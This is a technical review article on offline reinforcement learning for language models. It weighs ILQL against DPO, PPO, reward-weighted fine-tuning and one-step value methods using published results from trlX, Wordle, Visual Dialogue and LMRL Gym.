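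$$\hat\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_l(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_w(a\mid s)}{\pi_l(a\mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ above 1, the target goes beyond the better version. For example, if there are two possible tokens and the principles raise the probability of one from 30% to 60%, its target probability with $\alpha = 1.4$ is 71%. The target follows ILQL's sampling rule, with a log-ratio in place of the learned advantage. ILQL would generate text from the steered probabilities, whereas this method trains the policy to match them by minimizing the squared difference in log-probability at each token. In effect, it trains the actor that ILQL leaves out, without a reward model, a value network or preference labels.

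With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the method beat DPO by 9 to 18 percentage points and PPO by 3 to 16 on three models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. It also beat prompting with the principles alone by 9 to 15 points, so the training improved on the prompt it learned from.

None of this shows that fixed data is enough, because the policy generates new responses throughout training. The method also needs a better version of the model for contrast. It could not directly use a log of which customers came back.

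### Fine-tuning weighted by reward

A log of scored conversations allows something simpler still: imitate every conversation, but give each one a weight equal to its reward. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, derive this from the goal of maximizing average reward. If $\pi_0$ wrote the data and no reward is negative, the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ gives

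$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,r\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\,r\log\pi\,] + \text{constant}.$$

The right side is a weighted supervised training objective, so improving it raises a lower bound on the average reward. The bound is exact only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$ and loosens as $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_0$.

In the shoe example, the weights change the proportions from 10%, 40% and 50% in the data to 33%, 0% and 67%, raising the average reward from 0.3 to 0.6. If 9 were added to every reward, the weights would be nearly equal and the policy would hardly change. The researchers therefore also tried a standardized version, which subtracts the average reward for the same task and divides by the standard deviation. This makes some weights negative, so the lower bound no longer holds.

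They tested both versions on six question-answering datasets with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The model attempted each task three times in three-step conversations, and GPT-4o scored the results. These are the accuracies when the prompt asked for written reasoning:

| Dataset | Untrained | Filtered fine-tuning | Stepwise DPO | Standardized reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 37.7% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 79.9% |
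| MMLU | 27.7% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 70.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 36.3% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| SciQA | 49.6% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 92.5% |
| CoSQL | 20.0% | 61.7% | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| MathDial | 0.0% | 4.7% | 14.7% | 19.3% |

Counting six more experiments without written reasoning, the standardized version had the highest accuracy in seven of twelve. Training was meant to raise the reward, which was GPT-4o's score, but the average score fell from 5.87 to 5.59 out of 10 on MMLU and from 5.65 to 4.87 on CoSQL. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from answers in a format that the automatic check accepts.

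The simulated user also followed a script, asking for a solution, encouraging the model to think harder and requesting a final answer. Nothing the model wrote could change the user's behavior, so the test lacked the uncertainty that makes value functions attractive. Mukherjee and colleagues did not compare their method with Q-SFT, PPO or GRPO, partly because they believed these methods need token-level reward models. ILQL, however, can be trained with only a reward at the end.

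*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* directly compares ILQL with simple methods. Each method picked the best of several replies that the same small model had written for a service agent. A reply received a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to what the human agent wrote.

| Method used to pick replies | Retail support | Movie tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.1% | 38.8% |
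| Filtered fine-tuning | 26.6% | 42.6% |
| Reward-conditioned training | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| ILQL | 28.5% | 43.9% |

Reward-conditioned training shows the model each text's reward during training, then prompts it with the highest reward at generation. ILQL did better on one dataset and about the same on the other. The study used it only to rank replies because it worked better as a ranker than as a generator. On the retail data, 32.1% of the replies written by the reward-conditioned model succeeded. The paper suggests that single replies give Q-learning nothing to combine, because texts that diverge never return to a shared state.

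### How implicit rewards generalize

DPO needs no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can generalize poorly, a weakness that its derivation does not reveal. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, with the same data and loss. One model in each pair had an explicit output head, and the other used DPO's log-ratio. In a small test, the chosen responses expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit model still scored 100%, but the implicit model scored only about 2%, far below chance.

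This happens because tokens compete for probability. Raising the probability of "Yes" lowers the probability of other likely openings, including "Sure", so a response with the same meaning can lose implicit reward. An explicit head takes as input the model's internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for both wordings. In a simplified setting with frozen representations and one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on tokens that did not appear in training.

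Their larger tests used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | General chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same mathematics dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
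| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards were fragile when the wording changed but transferred better from chat to mathematics and code, which the theory does not explain. The tests measured how well models rank responses, and a policy that ranks poorly can still write good text.

ILQL may not avoid this problem. Its V-head resembles an explicit reward head, but its Q-heads produce a separate number for each token, and the conservatism term lowers the values of synonyms in the same way.

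Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, identify a further weakness, which the incomplete shoe data illustrated: a label for a whole response constrains only the sum of its token rewards, so many ways of dividing that sum fit equally well. They keep the log-ratio but train it as a value. At every position, the average log-ratio so far must predict whether the finished answer will be correct. They then tested how well several reward models could locate the first error in a mathematical solution, scored by F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms:

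| Base model | DPO rewards | Prefix values | Explicit token-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

The benefit was much smaller for choosing among complete answers. On the 8-billion-parameter model, prefix values scored 46.8 and DPO rewards scored 46.7. In online training of the smallest model, adding DPO's token rewards to GRPO lowered average accuracy from 14.5% to 14.0%, while adding prefix values raised it to 16.3%.

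This method returns to learned values, but unlike ILQL, it has no separate value head and does not bootstrap. It learns to predict the success rate of the policy that generated the data, so in the shoe example it would still rate "No" above "Yes". Gao and colleagues rely on online training to update the values as the policy improves.

### Conversations and graded rewards

Supporters of value functions can reply that the DPO result doesn't cover the tasks they care about, such as conversation. In a conversation, the next state depends on the other person's reply, so the intermediate values no longer cancel, and the sum keeps a term for how much better or worse the replies were than expected. DPO also requires the two conversations being compared to start in the same state, which logged conversations rarely do. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) removes this requirement and includes DPO as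 a special case for one-step decisions, but it does so by learning a Q-function, which is a kind of value function.

Long outputs raise a similar objection. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DPO penalizes an entire chain of reasoning for one mistake, and recommends classic RLHF for long tasks. DPO gives every token in a rejected response the same weight in an update, so only comparisons with other responses can separate the mistake from the rest. DPO can still work on long tasks. In *Agent Q*, DPO on whole multi-step attempts raised an agent's score from 28.6% to 37.5%, while filtered fine-tuning reached 31.3%.

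Preference pairs also discard the size of a reward, which ILQL uses. Suppose a chatbot can offer a refund, which is always worth 1 to the shop, or an exchange, which is worth 10 in 40% of conversations and 0 in the rest. If the higher-scoring conversation in each pair is preferred, the refund beats the exchange 60% of the time and DPO favors it. A value network trained with squared error learns that the exchange is worth 4 on average.

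Reward-weighted fine-tuning would also favor the exchange, so graded rewards alone do not justify a value network. But this method gives every turn of a conversation the same weight, so a good opening gets little credit if the conversation later goes wrong. Bellman updates can credit that opening for better continuations elsewhere in the data.

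## Does it match PPO on human preferences?

ILQL came close to PPO but did not match it in the only study that compared them using human judges. Using their own library, trlX, Havrilla and colleagues trained models of up to 20 billion parameters with each method to summarize Reddit posts and answer users helpfully. They report that ILQL needed only a fraction of PPO's compute. Several details of the study's design make the size of the gap in human preference hard to judge.

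### The trlX study

The summarization task used TL;DR, a public collection of Reddit posts. About 130,000 posts come with a human-written summary. A second part contains about 92,500 training comparisons, each with a post, two summaries and a judge's choice. According to Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial that builds the same pipeline with trlX, the competing summaries were written by pretrained models with no training on the task, supervised models of 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, and people.

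For PPO, Havrilla and colleagues followed the three stages of classic RLHF. They fine-tuned four models, from 440 million to 20 billion parameters, on the human-written summaries. They then trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the comparisons and ran PPO with its scores as the reward. ILQL needed only one stage. They gave chosen summaries a reward of $+1$ and rejected ones $-1$, then trained a pretrained model directly on the labeled texts. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because it helped ILQL little.

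Raters then compared each trained model with the supervised model of the same size. They picked the better of two summaries and scored coverage, clarity and inconsistency from 1 to 7. PPO beat the supervised model more than 70% of the time at 6 and 20 billion parameters, and ILQL did slightly worse than PPO. The paper reports "greater than 10% win-rates" for both methods at most sizes. This presumably means 10 points above an even split, since a 10% win rate would mean that raters usually preferred the supervised model.

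Automatic scores would have led to a different conclusion, because the 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model scored slightly below its supervised baseline on ROUGE. ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

ILQL's summaries were distinctly shorter than PPO's and even shorter than the baseline's. Raters still often preferred them to the baseline's because they covered the key points better. The study doesn't explain the brevity, but one possible cause is discounting. The ILQL run logged on Weights & Biases used $\gamma = 0.99$. The human-written summaries in TL;DR are 24 to 48 tokens long, and at that discount a reward of $+1$ on the last token is worth 0.79 at the start of a 24-token summary and 0.62 at the start of a 48-token one. A model guided by these values would tend to finish early. This is a guess, because the paper lists settings for supervised fine-tuning,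 the reward model and PPO but not for ILQL.

The dialogue task used the helpfulness part of a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Each example is a conversation that ends with a user message, followed by a chosen and a rejected response. Havrilla and colleagues fine-tuned baselines of 160 million to 20 billion parameters on the chosen responses and started PPO from them. The reward model matched the human choice on 72% of test pairs. PPO training also used extra prompts generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for a total of 200,000 prompts. ILQL again learned from responses labeled $+1$ and $-1$.

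Both methods beat the baseline at least 60% of the time at every size. Raters were told to choose the more helpful response even when the user asked for something harmful, so these win rates don't measure harmlessness.

Havrilla and colleagues call offline training "competitive" in their paper's abstract and describe ILQL's win rates as "close to PPO" in the introduction. But in the limitations section they write that offline methods such as ILQL are easier to implement and cheaper to run but "still do not achieve the same performance" as PPO.

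### How large is the gap?

Both sets of win rates are against the supervised baseline, so they compare PPO with ILQL only indirectly. Suppose PPO beats the baseline 70% of the time and ILQL beats it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that PPO beats ILQL are then

$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.6/0.4} = 1.56,$$

which is a win rate of 61%. But the model assumes that one hidden strength explains every choice. If raters liked PPO's summaries for their detail and ILQL's for their brevity, a direct comparison could come out quite differently.

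With 100 comparisons per model, a 10-point difference between two methods could also easily be due to chance, since a 60% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. A 10-point difference would need about 170 comparisons per method to be statistically significant, and a 5-point difference would need about 700. A dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, contains responses from ILQL dialogue models of four sizes to 100 prompts. If the raters worked from a set of about that size, the study could detect only a large gap between ILQL and PPO.

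The dialogue baseline may also have been easy to beat. Havrilla and colleagues remark that pretrained models were already fairly strong on this task with only a suitable prompt. Their benchmark scores, discussed below, suggest that supervised fine-tuning had damaged the larger baselines. PPO started from these models and had to overcome any damage, whereas ILQL probably did not.

However, PPO may have been tuned more carefully. The paper describes how its researchers chose PPO's batch size, reward normalization and learning rate, but doesn't do the same for ILQL, whose results depend on $\tau$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Better ILQL settings might have closed the gap, or the published results might already be the best of many attempts.

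### Turning choices into rewards

ILQL needs a reward for each text, but judges only choose between pairs of texts. Havrilla and colleagues tried using the reward model's scores as labels and were surprised to find that labels of $+1$ and $-1$ worked better on both tasks.

They suspect that the reward model sometimes scored the rejected response above the chosen one, which added noise. That is plausible, because the model disagreed with the human choice on 28% of test pairs. But it probably disagreed less often on its training pairs, and some of the disagreements must come from the judges' own inconsistency.

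Reward scaling could also explain the result. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so its average score can vary from prompt to prompt for no good reason. In the Weights & Biases tutorial, the raw scores varied so much that the PPO code subtracts the score of the human-written summary of the same post. The trlX trainer for ILQL only rescales rewards across the whole dataset to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with no correction for each prompt.

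Suppose the chosen response usually scores 1 point above the rejected one, while the average for a prompt varies with a standard deviation of 2. After rescaling, the two responses are only 0.49 apart, whereas labels of $+1$ and $-1$ are still 2 apart. With the same $\beta$, the reward model's scores would steer toward chosen responses about four times more weakly than the labels would. Unless the researchers raised $\beta$ to compensate, the results of their comparison may reflect the scale of the rewards more than their accuracy.

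The labels also teach the network something different from a reward model's score. If a text beats its opponent with probability $p$, its average label is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1,$$

and squared error moves the Q-value of the last token toward this average. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The table uses the same opponent throughout:

| Chance of winning | Average label | Log-odds |
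|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.60 |

If the text's Bradley–Terry score is $d$ points above its opponent's, the average label is $\tanh(d/2)$, which flattens out as $d$ grows. The labels therefore barely distinguish a good text from an excellent one. If one token leads to a text with a 99% chance of winning and another to a text with an 80% chance, ILQL with exact values and $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds in favor of the better token by $e^{0.38} = 1.5$. The ideal RLHF policy with $\lambda = 1$ multiplies them by 25. No single $\beta$ reproduces the reward model's spacing. With $\beta = 8.4$, ILQL would match the factor of 25, but it would then favor the 80% text over a 50% text by a factor of about 160, whereas RLHF would favor it by a factor of 4.

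This isn't obviously a fault. The average label rises linearly with the chance of winning, so maximizing it means winning as many comparisons as possible, which is how the study measured success. Log-odds rise more when a 99% chance improves to 99.9% (2.3 points) than when an even chance improves to 80% (1.4 points). Few datasets contain enough comparisons to tell 99% from 99.9%, so the average label may also be a safer target.

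A more serious problem is that a text's label depends on the text it is compared with, which is not an input to the value network. For example, four texts might have Bradley–Terry scores of $-2$ (terrible), 0 (mediocre), 2 (excellent) and 3 (superb). If the mediocre text is compared with the terrible one and the excellent text with the superb one, their average labels are 0.76 and $-0.46$ respectively. ILQL then learns to assign a higher value to the mediocre text than to the excellent one.

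Random pairing would prevent this. A better text is more likely to be preferred over any given alternative, so if all texts are compared with texts from the same pool, their average labels rank them correctly. The ranking can be wrong when good texts are mostly compared with other good texts. Anthropic's data may have this problem. About half of the pairs that Havrilla and colleagues drew on came from a prompted language model, and the rest came from re-ranking that model's responses. If re-ranking kept the better candidates, a rejected response from a re-ranked pair could easily be better than a chosen response from a pair that wasn't re-ranked. TL;DR could have a similar problem because its texts come from a mix of writers.

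Reward models and DPO largely avoid the problem because their losses depend only on the difference between the two texts in a pair. A value-based method can do the same. For text, rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward implied by a network's own values,

$$\hat r(h_t, a_t) = Q(h_t, a_t) - \gamma V(h_{t+1}).$$

Summing these over each response and putting the two totals into the Bradley–Terry loss trains the values directly on the comparison, without $+1$ and $-1$ labels. *Inverse Preference Learning* uses this idea and tests it with IQL, keeping the expectile loss for V. Its experiments did not involve text, so we don't know whether the idea would improve ILQL.

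### Benchmark scores

RLHF can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the preferences it learns, a side effect that researchers call the alignment tax. Havrilla and colleagues looked for it by running the dialogue models on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. ILQL seemed to do much better than PPO. Here are the scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, and the averages of all six tests:

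| Model | TriviaQA, 1.4B | TriviaQA, 6.9B | TriviaQA, 20B | Average, 1.4B | Average, 6.9B | Average, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4.8% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 32.5% | 40.7% | 48.5% |
| Supervised | 1.6% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| Supervised, then PPO | 1.1% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 28.9% | 33.7% | 38.3% |
| ILQL | 1.5% | 14.9% | 25.1% | 30.9% | 39.7% | 48.2% |
| PPO without supervised stage | – | 14.9% | 22.7% | – | 41.9% | 46.8% |

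PPO is not to blame for the losses. They appear after supervised fine-tuning, and PPO leaves the scores almost unchanged. When Havrilla and colleagues ran PPO directly on the pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, it matched ILQL on TriviaQA and did slightly better on average. At 20 billion parameters ILQL was slightly ahead. They conclude that the tax comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning. (They could skip this stage only for the two largest sizes, because smaller models failed to improve their reward without it.)

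The fall on TriviaQA may also overstate how much the supervised models forgot. A model trained on conversations may give the right answer in a chatty sentence that an automatic check marks wrong. On ARC Easy, where the model chooses among given answers to science questions, the supervised 6.9-billion-parameter model fell only from 66.7% to 60.6%.

The paper does not state whether its ILQL dialogue models started from pretrained models, as its summary models did. If they did, that would easily explain ILQL's good scores. The scores strongly suggest a pretrained start at the two largest sizes, since a 20-billion-parameter model that had dropped to 4.1% on TriviaQA would be very unlikely to recover to 25.1% by training on preference labels.

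ILQL skips the supervised stage but still involves imitation. The imitation term in trlX's ILQL loss had a weight of 1 in the logged Weights & Biases run. If the dialogue runs used the same weight, ILQL imitated much the same conversations as the supervised models but kept its scores at the larger sizes. The damage might then come from how the supervised stage was run. Its learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, at least six times PPO's, and gentler training might have done less harm. ILQL doesn't always prevent the damage, though, since the 1.4-billion-parameter ILQL model lost about as much on TriviaQA as its supervised counterpart.

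The test scores may not describe the model that the raters judged. In the trlX code, the learned values steer only the library's own text generator. Multiple-choice tests typically compare the probabilities of given answers using the language model's ordinary output, which is unsteered. Havrilla and colleagues do not say whether they applied steering during these tests. If they did not, the scores belong to a model with most of its preference training switched off, so its resemblance to the pretrained model is unsurprising.

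The human evaluation of dialogue has a related gap. It compared ILQL with PPO that started from a supervised fine-tuned model, but not with PPO that started from the pretrained model, which would have been the fairest comparison if ILQL also started from that model.

### Cost in training and in use

Havrilla and colleagues found that generating a batch of responses during PPO training can take up to ten times as long as one training pass over it. Their summarization runs made four passes over each batch, so at that limit generation would take 10 of every 14 hours, not counting time spent running the reward model. PPO's extra models also take up hardware. The setup in trlX's *Examples* uses eight 80-gigabyte GPUs to train a 6-billion-parameter dialogue model and reserves one for the reward model. ILQL with labels of $+1$ and $-1$ needs neither generation during training nor a reward model.

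The study measured how long ILQL took to reach its highest reward on the dialogue data. Multiplying by the number of GPUs gives the total cost:

| Model | Minutes | GPUs | GPU-hours | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B | 286 | 16 | 76 | −1.77 |
| 6.9B with LoRA | 58 | 16 | 15 | −1.68 |
| 20B | 156 | 32 | 83 | −1.88 |
| 20B with LoRA | 28 | 16 | 7 | −1.89 |

LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, cut ILQL's cost by a factor of 5 to 11 with little or no loss of reward. In the study's tests on a simple sentiment task, it also cut the memory PPO needed for a 6.9-billion-parameter model to about a third.

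The paper gives no comparable figure for PPO, but its speed tests allow a rough estimate. In a separate benchmark, PPO processed 0.41 samples per second on each GPU with a model of 6.7 billion parameters. The dialogue runs took 9,000 steps with a batch of 128, or 1.15 million samples. At that speed they would need about 780 GPU-hours, or about 195 if each generated response were used for four steps. That is between 2.6 and 10 times ILQL's 76 GPU-hours. The estimate mixes different models and settings, and it compares a full PPO run with ILQL's time to its best result, but it still makes the claim of a large saving believable.

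These figures make the original ILQL design look better than it is, though, because trlX uses one transformer, while Snell and colleagues use three and need about twice the training time of supervised learning.

Even the heads are large, because they cover the whole vocabulary. In Snell and colleagues' design, each head has two layers, with a middle layer twice as wide as the transformer's internal representation. On GPT-2 small, which they used, the two Q-heads together have about 157 million parameters, more than the model's own 124 million. Heads of the same design on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would have about 450 million parameters each. Two Q-heads and a target copy of each would add about 1.8 billion parameters, or about a quarter of the model's size. CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the library's main page, suggests dropping one of the Q-heads when memory runs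 out, though this removes the pair's protection against overestimates.

The original ILQL design loses its computational savings from training as people use the model, because it runs two transformers at generation and so needs roughly twice the computation per response of a PPO-trained model. PPO's dialogue runs generated between about 290,000 and 1.15 million responses during training. After ILQL has served about that many responses of similar length, the extra computation equals what it saved by not generating text in training. A popular chatbot would pass that point within a day, but a research prototype might never reach it. The trlX version uses a single transformer, so it keeps most of the saving.

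### Later comparisons

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between ILQL and PPO on human preference data. The closest successor, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), tests a new method of the same name on summarization and single-turn dialogue. Like ILQL, the method learns Q-values for individual tokens, but it trains online on text the model generates. It matched PPO at optimizing the KL-penalized reward, and language-model judges consistently preferred its responses to PPO's.

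That result counts against the idea that ILQL fell short simply because it learns Q-values for language. But the method's inventors prove that it is, in a specific sense, equivalent to a version of PPO, so the result is weak evidence about expectiles or steering. ILQL's shortfall could come from the fixed dataset, the labels of $+1$ and $-1$ or the choice of settings. To separate these causes, an experiment would need to start ILQL and PPO from the same model, give them the same prompts and have people compare their responses directly.

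## Does repeated value updating beat simpler estimates?

ILQL applies Bellman updates repeatedly, while one-step value methods guide generation using the average reward that followed each token in the data. In comparisons, one-step methods usually achieve most of the improvement over imitation. Repeated updates do clearly better in mazes and with some dialogue rewards, but worse on several other tasks.

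### Wordle

In the game Wordle, a player has six tries to find a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, colors show which letters occur in the word and which are in the right place. Snell and colleagues gave a reward of −1 for every wrong guess, so a player who finds the word on the third try scores −2, and one who never finds it scores −6. They trained networks with the GPT-2 small design from scratch, using single letters as tokens.

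The one-step baseline in the ILQL paper was ILQL itself with $\tau = 0.5$. It still bootstraps, but toward the average value of the actions in the data rather than the highest values, so the comparison tests the effect of the expectile, not of bootstrapping itself.

For the first dataset, three programs played the games:

| Program | Share of games | How it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9% | guesses the word that should reveal the most |
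| Mediocre | 45.5% | half the time guesses at random, otherwise picks a word that fits the clues |
| Misleading | 45.5% | copies the strong program's first two guesses, then keeps repeating them |

Strong openings appear in 54.5% of these games, but the misleading program wastes five out of six of them. Suppose strong play averages −3, mediocre play −5 and misleading play −6. A strong opening then averages

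$$\frac{9 \times (-3) + 45.5 \times (-6)}{54.5} = -5.5,$$

so a one-step method prefers the mediocre openings. The expectile of the same outcomes at $\tau = 0.9$ is −4.1, which puts the strong openings ahead. The trained networks followed this pattern: ILQL tended to value the strong openings more highly, and the one-step method tended to do the opposite. That confirms the mechanism, though on data built to defeat one-step methods, and the evidence consists of value estimates, not game scores.

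The second dataset came from 214,930 games that people posted on Twitter. The posts show only the colors, so the researchers used a 200-word list to fill in words that would have produced those colors.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Strong program, for reference | −1.75 |
| ILQL | −2.13 |
| One-step values | −2.23 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −2.38 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −2.61 |

One-step values account for 0.38 of ILQL's 0.48-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Repeated updates add the other 0.10, or one fewer wrong guess every ten games. The published margins of error are 0.03 for each score, so the difference is probably real for these two models.

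It is less clear that ILQL's lead would hold if both methods were tuned equally. Its score is the best of twelve combinations of $\tau$ and $\beta$, while the one-step score of −2.23 is the best of four. Excluding the runs that ignored the behavior model, ILQL beat the one-step score in four of nine combinations, equaled it in one and fell short in four. Those four included all three runs at $\tau = 0.9$, which suggests that too much optimism about later guesses was worse than none on this data.

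The runs that ignored the behavior model and always picked the letter with the highest Q-value scored −6.00 at every $\tau$, including 0.5, so they never found a single word. This is probably because the conservatism weight $\alpha$ was only 0.0001 for Wordle, so training barely lowered the values of letters that never appeared in a given position. Because the game also accepted any five letters as a guess, only the behavior model kept the guesses close to real words.

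### Visual Dialogue

In the Visual Dialogue task, the trained model sees a picture's caption and asks questions, a second model that can see the picture answers them, and a third tries to identify the picture from the conversation. Snell and colleagues trained the questioner on three rewards.

The standard reward is −1 per turn until the true picture ranks above half of the pictures that were ahead of it at the start. If 200 pictures fit the caption better than the true one, the game ends once fewer than 100 rank above it. The "yes/no" reward subtracts another 2 whenever the answer is exactly "yes" or "no". This penalty depends on the other speaker's words, so the model has to learn which of its questions lead to such answers. The "conservative" version subtracts 2 for any answer containing an item from a longer list, such as "not", "can't", "maybe" or "looks", to catch yes-or-no questions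 that got a wordier reply.

| Method | Standard | Yes/no | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| One-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

On the standard reward, ILQL scores below filtered fine-tuning, but the differences between all four scores are within the margin of error. People had already asked good questions, so no method had much room to improve. The altered rewards penalize questions that are common in the dataset, and imitation does badly on them.

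The improvement came from asking different questions. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 5.6 points lower on the yes/no reward than on the standard one, which amounts to 2.8 plain yes-or-no answers per dialogue. The ILQL model trained on the yes/no reward received almost no such answers and still scored −5.41 on the standard reward, so avoiding these questions lowered its standard score little. High-scoring models could still ask redundant questions. In one sample dialogue, the model trained on the conservative reward asked the color of people's shirts and pants, then asked about both again.

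One-step values achieve 94% of ILQL's gain over ordinary fine-tuning on the yes/no reward and 88% on the conservative one. The remaining gap on the yes/no reward is 0.34 points, less than twice its margin of error. On the conservative reward, the gap is 1.06 points, about four times its margin of error. ILQL also beat one-step values there at every combination of $\tau$ and $\beta$ when both methods used the same $\beta$. This is the best evidence in the original paper that repeated updates help with natural language.

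### Changing one part at a time

Snell and colleagues used the yes/no reward to test the rest of ILQL's design. The last column shows how much each method's score varied with its settings, as a standard deviation:

| Method | Best score | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| CHAI (whole utterances) | −5.57 | 1.11 |
| ILQL on whole utterances | −5.89 | 0.51 |
| One-step values | −5.91 | 0.35 |
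| ILQL with a trained actor (AWR) | −5.96 | 2.82 |
| Reward-conditioned training | −6.70 | 1.15 |
| CQL on tokens | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| One-step values on whole utterances | −7.35 | 0.21 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −7.48 | 0.72 |
| ψ-learning | −10.05 | 0.60 |

The comparison with CQL tests the expectile most directly. CQL keeps ILQL's network and conservatism term but takes an explicit maximum over the whole vocabulary when it computes targets. Its best score was 1.75 points below ILQL's, and with a conservatism weight ten times smaller or larger, it fell to between −10 and −13. Repeated updates with this explicit maximum did much worse than no repeated updates. ψ-learning, which uses a smoothed maximum and adds the behavior model's log-probability to the reward, often produced incomprehensible text. The researchers say more careful tuning might have helped it.

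IQL trains its actor with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of weighted imitation. Starting from the same learned values, an actor trained this way with $\beta = 4$ scored −5.96, close to ILQL. With $\beta = 8$, the actor scored −11.75, worse than ordinary fine-tuning, while steering with $\beta = 8$ scored −5.92. These results support leaving the actor out of ILQL.

The utterance-level methods sample up to 16 candidate questions and keep the one with the highest value, which takes time:

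| Method | Seconds per dialogue |
|---|---|
| ILQL on tokens | 5.1 |
| CHAI | 12.1 |
| One-step values on whole utterances | 20.4 |
| ILQL on whole utterances | 22.1 |

CHAI, an earlier chatbot method that applies CQL to utterances, matched ILQL's best score, but it was more sensitive to its settings and needed over 30 hours of preprocessing to generate alternative questions for the training data. Repeated updates raised the score by 1.46 points at the utterance level and 0.34 at the token level, and the experiments do not show why the gains differed.

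### Eight games and conversations

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) offers a broader comparison, using a benchmark of eight text games and dialogues. Two of ILQL's inventors helped build it. The scores below are from 2023, though the references in *ResearchGym* (2026) list the paper as published at ICML in 2025. The benchmark's one-step method, Monte Carlo values, trains each token's value directly on the discounted reward the conversation later earned, without bootstrapping or an expectile. These values then steer the behavior model as in ILQL.

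On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the lowest possible score, 50 is the average of the training data and 100 is the maximum. Two of the tasks come in a version that tells the player where it is and a version that does not:

| Task | Filtered fine-tuning | Monte Carlo values | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
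| House navigation, position given | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| House navigation, position hidden | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL's large leads over Monte Carlo values are in the maze and house tasks, where the data contains only pieces of good routes. The maze has three regions, and no walk in the dataset crosses from one to another, so the only walks that reach the goal start near it. In the house, the player must carry stale food to the fridge. The data comes from two programs, one that moves well in half of the rooms and at random in the other half, and one that does the reverse. Repeated updates can join pieces of different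 walks because the text gives the player's position, so walks with different histories arrive in recognizably the same place, which rarely happens in ordinary prose.

Monte Carlo values beat ILQL in the endgames and all three dialogue tasks. In Guess My City, where the model asks questions to find out where someone is from, it asked an average of 11.2 unsuccessful questions with Monte Carlo values and 12.5 with ILQL. (The reported scores for this task are 75 for ILQL and 49.9 for PPO, but applying the benchmark's formula to the raw scores gives 81 and 68. The order of the methods stays the same.) In Car Dealer, ILQL scored below the average of its training data.

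Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that bootstrapped learning may be harder to scale to complex language. That fits the dialogue results but not the chess endgame results, because the endgame text is only chess notation. Agents using Monte Carlo values won 69% of the endgames, while ILQL agents won 57%.

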